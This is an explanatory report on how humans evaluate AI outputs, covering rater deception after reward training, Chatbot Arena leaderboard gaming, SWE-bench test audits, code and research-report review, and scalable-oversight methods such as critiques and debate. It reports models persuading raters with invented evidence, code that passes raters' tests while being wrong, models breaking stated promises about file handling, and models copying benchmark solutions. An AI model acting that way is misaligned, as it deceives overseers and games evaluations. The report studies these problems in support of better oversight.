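The models invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more believable. One rater cited an argument's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing with it. The programs became harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

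Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters used the full three minutes in the reading task, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the mistakes didn't come from less effort either. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

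The time limit is the most obvious weakness of the experiment. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read, but raters had only three minutes. They had to rely on the model's argument, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the training. Wen and colleagues note that people who rate real systems often spend about a minute. The limit is therefore realistic for much of the feedback companies collect, but readers with an hour, or with a critique from another system, might judge the arguments better.

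The programming result is less certain than the reading result. The programming experiment used a stand-in for human feedback as its reward, and with only ten raters, the increase in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and didn't get better at either task. A more capable model might win approval partly by being right more often. To learn how general the effect is, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with stronger models and with raters who have time to read the passage.

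Developers who check a few outputs for this problem are raters too, and the same arguments can persuade them. Wen and colleagues also examined their model's internal activity, using a method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their model, the method did little better than guessing.

Raters can't check some claims by reading the text, however long they have. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes models that promised to open files one at a time and then processed them in a batch. Nine raters who saw only the text didn't recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the instructions, though this was a small test by a single researcher.

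### Chatbot Arena and the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, uses preference ratings to rank systems. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed systems, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site converts the votes into one score per system with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the reward model's formula. The difference between two scores predicts how often visitors will prefer one system to the other. On the usual scale, a system with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

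Visitors to the Arena, rather than researchers, choose the prompts, so it avoids one problem of a curated test set. But visitors favor certain formats and subjects, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models. Part of the best score is luck when it is picked from many, as with the forty versions of the nature reserve's system.

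The researchers measured the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other systems ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

A company's private versions usually differ, and choosing the better one is ordinary product development. Only the part of the score due to luck is misleading, and it would disappear if the public score counted only votes cast after the company chose. Singh and colleagues simulated the total gain for versions that differ, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

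Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, so companies with more models on the site get more data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A company could therefore climb the ranking by training its model on what Arena visitors ask for and like, without making it better for anyone else.

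Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They say they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in too few comparisons. In December 2024, the operators published a policy of showing models at a consistent rate. In early 2025, the researchers still found that the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the rate for the smaller company Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Their evidence covers the site only up to April 2025.

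### Medical advice for the public

A vote on Chatbot Arena records which answer a visitor liked, but people also use chatbots to make decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots helped people decide what to do about a medical problem.

Three doctors wrote ten cases about everyday situations and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through cases with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

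| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In the group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The group without a model chose the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

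Information was lost in both directions. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full case and 69% of the time in conversation. This drop of about 26 points came from what the participants told the models or how the models interpreted it. At least another 34 points were lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. A reviewer who read only the models' replies would have missed this second loss.

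Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

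Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions as well. The models' answers included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The doctors who wrote the cases did much of the work that participants found difficult by putting the symptoms, medical history and habits together in one text. A model that received this text had no need to ask questions, but a participant had to decide which details to type and then which suggestion to believe. Real patients would have an even harder job, because they have to notice and describe their own symptoms, perhaps while frightened or in pain, without a doctor's description to copy from.

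Two tests without human participants failed to predict these problems. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and they did well on different cases.

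The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if any of the listed conditions was relevant, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would.

The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could add little on these ten cases, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and explained clearly which suggestion mattered most could help users much more.

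## Code and research reports: outputs that take experts hours to check

A rater can read a chatbot's answer in a minute or two, though she may still misjudge it. Checking a change to a large program can take an experienced programmer an hour or more. A research report by an AI system may contain hundreds of claims, each based on papers that someone has to find and read. Programmers have long used tests to automate part of code review, but research reports have no equivalent, so experts have to check them claim by claim.

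### Scoring a fix with a project's own tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a collection of programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem started as a bug report or request that the project's programmers later resolved. The system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passed both before and after the programmers' own fix, so a failure there means the system has broken something else. The system has no access to the tests and has to pass all of them.

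This scoring needs no rater for each answer, and unlike a single stored label on a photograph, it can in principle accept any fix that works, however different from the original. But the programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well.

In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to screen problems from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, looking for vague descriptions and tests that would reject a correct fix. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 problems that became a standard measure of programming ability.

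### OpenAI's audits of the tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

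They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

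The audit covered 138 problems that a model often failed, not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, but the true share may be higher because the other 362 weren't audited. Some of those may have the opposite fault, tests so lenient that a wrong fix passes. The model would rarely have failed such problems, so they would have been left out of the audit. All 82 faulty problems had passed review by three engineers in 2024.

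If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems from the description alone, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting, which it had evidently learned in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

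It withdrew that recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged problem and found 249 broken. The engineers formed their own opinions before looking at the software's analysis, which limited its influence on them. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Again, this could be too low, because the engineers didn't review the 445 problems that the filter had passed.

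The best models had reached 80.3% on this test, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if all its failures were on broken problems. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test for this reason.

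OpenAI sells models that are scored on these tests, so it has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. The second audit is more convincing on this point because it also casts doubt on the models' successes.

### What a passing test leaves unchecked

Even a sound test checks only the behaviour its writer thought of. The people who maintain a project also want to know whether a fix deals with the cause of a bug and whether the next programmer will understand the fix.

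A close check can find many faults in security patches written by AI systems. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) describes a study of such patches by researchers at 1Password, which makes password software. In 49.3% of cases the patch left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and in another 20.1% it removed the flaw but changed how the application behaved. Only 26% of the patches were clean. More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile or didn't fully fix the underlying problem. The AI systems did much better when the researchers gave them more background information, so these results partly reflect how little information they had.

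### Twice the output and the same review hours

A hypothetical team of reviewers has 100 hours a week to check 100 code changes, ten of them faulty. They spend an hour on each and notice 75% of the faults, so 2.5 faulty changes a week get through. Then the programmers start using AI and submit 200 changes a week, 20 of them faulty.

If the reviewers still spend an hour on each change, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait ten weeks for review. The reviewers can avoid the backlog by spending half an hour on each change. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't yet found a fault is always equally likely to find it in the next minute. Reviewers then find half of the faults in the first half hour, because a second half hour would find half of the rest and bring the total to 75%. With half-hour reviews, ten faulty changes a week get through.

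The team could also check only half of the changes and approve the rest unread.

| What the reviewers do | Backlog after ten weeks | Faulty changes approved each week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, one hour each (before AI) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 200 changes, one hour each | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 changes, half an hour each | 0 | 10 |
| Random half of the 200, one hour each | 0 | 12.5 |
| Riskier half, containing 16 of the 20 faults | 0 | 8 |

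Doubling the output and halving the time per change quadruples the number of faults that get through. Even more would get through if a reviewer needed 20 minutes to understand a change before she could find faults in it. A half-hour review would then leave ten minutes for finding faults, compared with 40 in an hour-long review, and about 14 faulty changes a week would get through. Choosing the riskier half of the changes for review works best among the options that avoid a backlog, as it did when Transpara was used to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists, but someone has to know which changes are risky.

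### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. A colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

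By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
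| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, by these figures. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without a comment. Pull requests also took longer to get through the process. The company therefore did everything in the hypothetical team's table to some extent.

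He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are outcome checks, like counting interval cancers, but a fault is counted only if someone notices it and soon fixes it. The researchers warn that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

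Review has held up better in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as before AI agents came into use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests it came from a few people who submitted many pull requests.

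### Reports that cost little to write

A company can ask its own developers to slow down, but it has less control over outsiders. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws in its software. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the surge in reports had overwhelmed reviewers. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and promised an update in early 2027.

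The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had closed their own bug bounty in January. ITPro reports that they once received seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours.

A false report may take seconds to generate and an hour to dismiss. If one report in five is valid and each takes an hour to check, reviewers spend five hours for every real flaw. If only one in 50 is valid, they spend 50 hours, even though they are just as good at judging reports. The nature reserve's fox detector had the same problem when most of its "fox" answers were wrong. Closing the programme saves those hours, but Google loses any valid reports that people would have sent.

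### Checking research reports claim by claim

Deep-research agents are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with references. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts can check such reports. The experts were doctoral students who had published as first author in their own fields, which included public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions, received reports from three agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test covered 15 reports, which implies only five experts.

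One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The researchers therefore sampled 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were central to its argument and those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts compared each claim with the published literature and marked it as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. They could mark a sentence as supported only if every part of it was.

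The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the others. They had confirmed 23 against the cited source and put an error into the other 120. In one, they switched the findings of two papers. In another, they changed a gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. A third claim had listed persistence as one of several factors in how well people learn to understand a spoken language, and the researchers changed it to the primary factor. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

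That score is lower than the 84% that someone would get by marking every hidden claim as unsupported, so the experts must have accepted many of the altered claims. They judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. If those 87 included all 23 genuine claims, the experts caught 64 of the 120 altered ones, or 53%. If the 87 included no genuine claims, they caught 73%, which is the most they could have caught.

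The score would probably be higher on ordinary claims because fewer of them are wrong. Of the test claims the researchers had not altered, 27% were unsupported. An expert who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the wrong ones would judge about 87% of claims correctly but still miss nearly half the errors.

### Who decides when an expert is overruled

Huang and colleagues then had the experts check their answers against those of AI agents, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its evidence. When the verdict differs from the current label, an auditor compares the two explanations and changes the label only if the agent's evidence is stronger. Over three rounds, each with a more capable agent, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, and finally 90.9%.

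In the study, the experts audited their own labels, so no one else could overrule them. They didn't know how good each agent was, and the researchers had warned them that both they and the agents made mistakes. In the first round, their final answers depended on whether they or the agent had been right initially.

| Expert's first answer | Agent's answer | Share of hidden claims | Expert's final answer was right |
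|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | Always |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | 80% of the time |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | 83% of the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | Never |

The experts usually accepted good corrections and rejected bad ones, so they did better than they had alone (61%) and better than the agent had alone (73%). Most of the improvement probably came from the agent's evidence, though some could have come from looking at the same claims again. When an expert and the agent had both been wrong, the expert never reached the right answer on a second look.

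For later versions of the labels, the researchers plan instead to let AI agents settle most disputes and have experts recheck the labels once the changes add up to more than 5% of them. They acknowledge that the labels could otherwise drift towards the habits of the agents that revise them.

This risk affects the agents' scores. The agent used in the last round, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, agrees with the final labels on 87.2% of the test claims, but some of that agreement may be because the agent persuaded the experts to change their answers. The hidden claims avoid this problem because the researchers fixed those answers in advance.

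### Errors planted in papers

Researchers have also planted errors in scientific papers to test the experts who review them for journals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three such trials. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine, and short training helped only a little.

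These figures may make reviewers look less observant than they are. A journal mainly needs reviewers to judge whether a paper should be published, not to list every error in it. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection and stop there. But in the second trial, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a flaw that should affect the decision to publish.

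AI systems have found larger shares of planted errors in recent tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 70.6% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in machine-learning papers. Two systems built specifically to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

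These numbers can't be fairly compared with the human ones, because the papers and the errors were different. Litvak also didn't count false alarms. A system that flagged every sentence would find every misstatement, and its user would be in the same position as Google's reviewers. When Litvak pooled the findings of all the systems, they covered 93 of the 100 errors, but pooling also combines their false alarms. If a system produces 40 objections to a paper and seven are correct, an expert still has to read all 40 to find the seven.

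None of the systems found the other seven errors in Litvak's test, all of which he had made by deleting information from the papers instead of changing it. A reader can check a wrong number against other numbers in the paper, but has to know what a paper of that kind should include to notice that a number is missing.

### Too many outputs, too long an output, too little knowledge

When Google paused its bug bounty, it had too many reports to check. A competent reviewer can judge a single report in a reasonable time, so more reviewers or fewer reports would solve the problem.

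Extra reviewers help less when a single output is too long. Building the DeepFact collection took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take 125 hours, more than three working weeks. Several people could split the claims, but then nobody would have read the whole report, and a conclusion in one part may depend on a figure in another. Huang and colleagues also found in a pilot study that raters concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. Checking a sample saves time but can miss many errors. If an expert checks 40 random claims out of 300 and finds nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 7.5% by the rule of three, or about 22 wrong claims.

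More time doesn't help much if the rater knows too little about the subject. In the same pilot study, people who specialised in one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked reports on a neighbouring area. Adding a second rater didn't reliably solve this. A second rater with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

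Showing raters the right answer afterwards can help establish whether they answered wrongly because they lacked knowledge or because they lacked time. When the doctoral students saw the hidden claims and how the researchers had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers. They may have agreed too readily, but this suggests that they knew enough to recognise the errors and had failed to find them among the other claims. Someone without their training might not have been able to tell whether the intended answers were right.

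### Proofs that a program can check

For some mathematics and some code, a program can do most of the rater's work. The author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program called a proof checker then verifies every step, and a fluent style has no effect on the result. A proof with 100,000 steps takes more computer time than one with ten, but no more of a person's attention. A person can also rely on the result without being able to follow the argument.

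People still have to check that the author proved the right thing. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and an AI system supplies one with a proof that "for every list, the output is in ascending order". Even if the proof checker accepts the proof, the program might return an empty list every time, which satisfies the statement because an empty list has nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Somebody has to notice this missing requirement, just as a reviewer has to notice information missing from a paper.

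The reader also has to check the definitions and any assumptions the author added without proof, since anything follows from contradictory assumptions. Reading the statement, definitions and assumptions is usually much quicker than reading the proof, but the reader has to know the subject.

A proof that the sorting program works would cover every possible list, not just the ones someone tested. But programmers can formally specify only some of what they want from code. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a fix that the next programmer will find easy to understand.

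A proof checker can help even less with most research reports. It could confirm that a conclusion follows from the figures in a report, but not that the figures are right. To check whether a gene occurs in one in 1,000 bacterial cells in soil or one in 300, an expert still has to find and read the paper that reports the measurement.

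## Experiments in helping raters with AI

A proof checker can't help with most research reports, so researchers have also tried giving raters an AI assistant. This work, called scalable oversight, aims to let people judge outputs they could not judge alone, even when the system that produced them is more capable than they are. Researchers hope that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. For example, the doctoral students who checked research reports missed many of the planted errors but recognised nearly all of them once someone pointed them out. However, an assistant can report flaws that don't exist or persuade a rater that a wrong answer is right.

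### Sandwiching

To test an assistant, researchers need to know the right answers, but the raters using it must not. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which an AI system is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the system to do the task as well as they can. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the result.

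Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with stored answers and letting participants interact with the model only through chat. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists of exam questions, some at professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model had the story in its input.

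| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better on both question sets than people alone or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to check whether the answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

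The results come from only four people per set. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had scored above 80% unaided, because the design requires people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when nobody knows it. They were overconfident, since when the group's vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

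### Deferring to the model when in doubt

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, participants averaged 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, because people would also send more messages about harder questions.

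But a rough calculation shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. She scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, the same as participants scored alone. If she accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57% of the time, she scores 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, almost exactly what participants scored with the model. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have gained 18 points without examining any of the model's arguments.

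This strategy catches the model's mistakes only on questions the person could have answered alone, so it gives no protection on the outputs that scalable oversight is meant for.

The results on QuALITY are better evidence that an assistant can help people check answers. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they couldn't already know the plots, but they could look up quotations in the text. Recchia and colleagues found no link on QuALITY between the length of a conversation and the accuracy of the answer.

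### Critiques of summaries and code

An assistant can also point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques of summaries. To test it, they had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Other raters listed every flaw they could find, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques. The people who wrote the summaries then judged which criticisms were valid.

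| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |

About 70% of the criticisms were valid in both groups, so the raters with help raised more false alarms only because they wrote more criticisms. They took little extra time, but they still missed more than half of the intended flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the model could often identify a poor summary without being able to describe what was wrong with it.

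OpenAI tried the same idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT both found far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

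Both models also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The researchers could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, and the longer ones caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they rejected, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without help.

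OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, meaning that contractors who compared critiques of the same code preferred the one written with CriticGPT's help in about 60% of cases. The figure doesn't measure how many more bugs the assisted reviewers found.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A persuasive critique could also have influenced the second rater.

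CriticGPT-style critiques did not significantly help contractors, however, in an experiment where a program could check their answers. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find one that worked, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

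### Debates before a human judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when the other side explains it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

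Early experiments gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. In one, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate without that advantage doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

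*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The drop was largest among judges who had started with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of their judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

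| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the first row, too few to rule out that the final score of 57.6% was no better than chance (50%). Debate clearly corrected some misconceptions, but the experiment provides less evidence about how reliably it leads people to the truth. The result for weighted votes is stronger, though it comes from regrouping the same kind of judgments after the fact. Judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate with each other (62.2%) than before (63.0%).

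Using a cheaper AI model as the judge would save developers money, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently improve the accuracy of such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Debate may also become less effective as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a fixed gap in ability. Success rates in all four games fell as the system being overseen grew stronger.

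### When the system is usually right

Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time makes debate look better than it might in practice. A judge who always agrees with such an adviser scores 50%. If a real system is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90%, so debate has to beat 90% to be worth using. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which people using an oversight method did better than people advised by a leading model that chose for itself which answer to defend.

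In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw an argument for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time,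 so checking them did not improve accuracy.

On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Good research should not raise average confidence in wrong answers, although it can reasonably do so in individual cases, because finding nothing against an answer is a reason to believe it. Several participants wrote that they accepted the answer because nothing they found contradicted it. The list of questions gave them limited help. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

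This resembles the automation bias that radiologists showed with mammograms, and better assistants could make it worse. The extended version of the same work, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Because those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate.

One reply is that people can learn whom to trust if they find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them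 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better. Feedback may therefore have helped Bowman's participants too. A company could give raters similar practice by mixing in outputs with known answers, but raters might then trust the assistant too much on harder outputs whose answers nobody knows.

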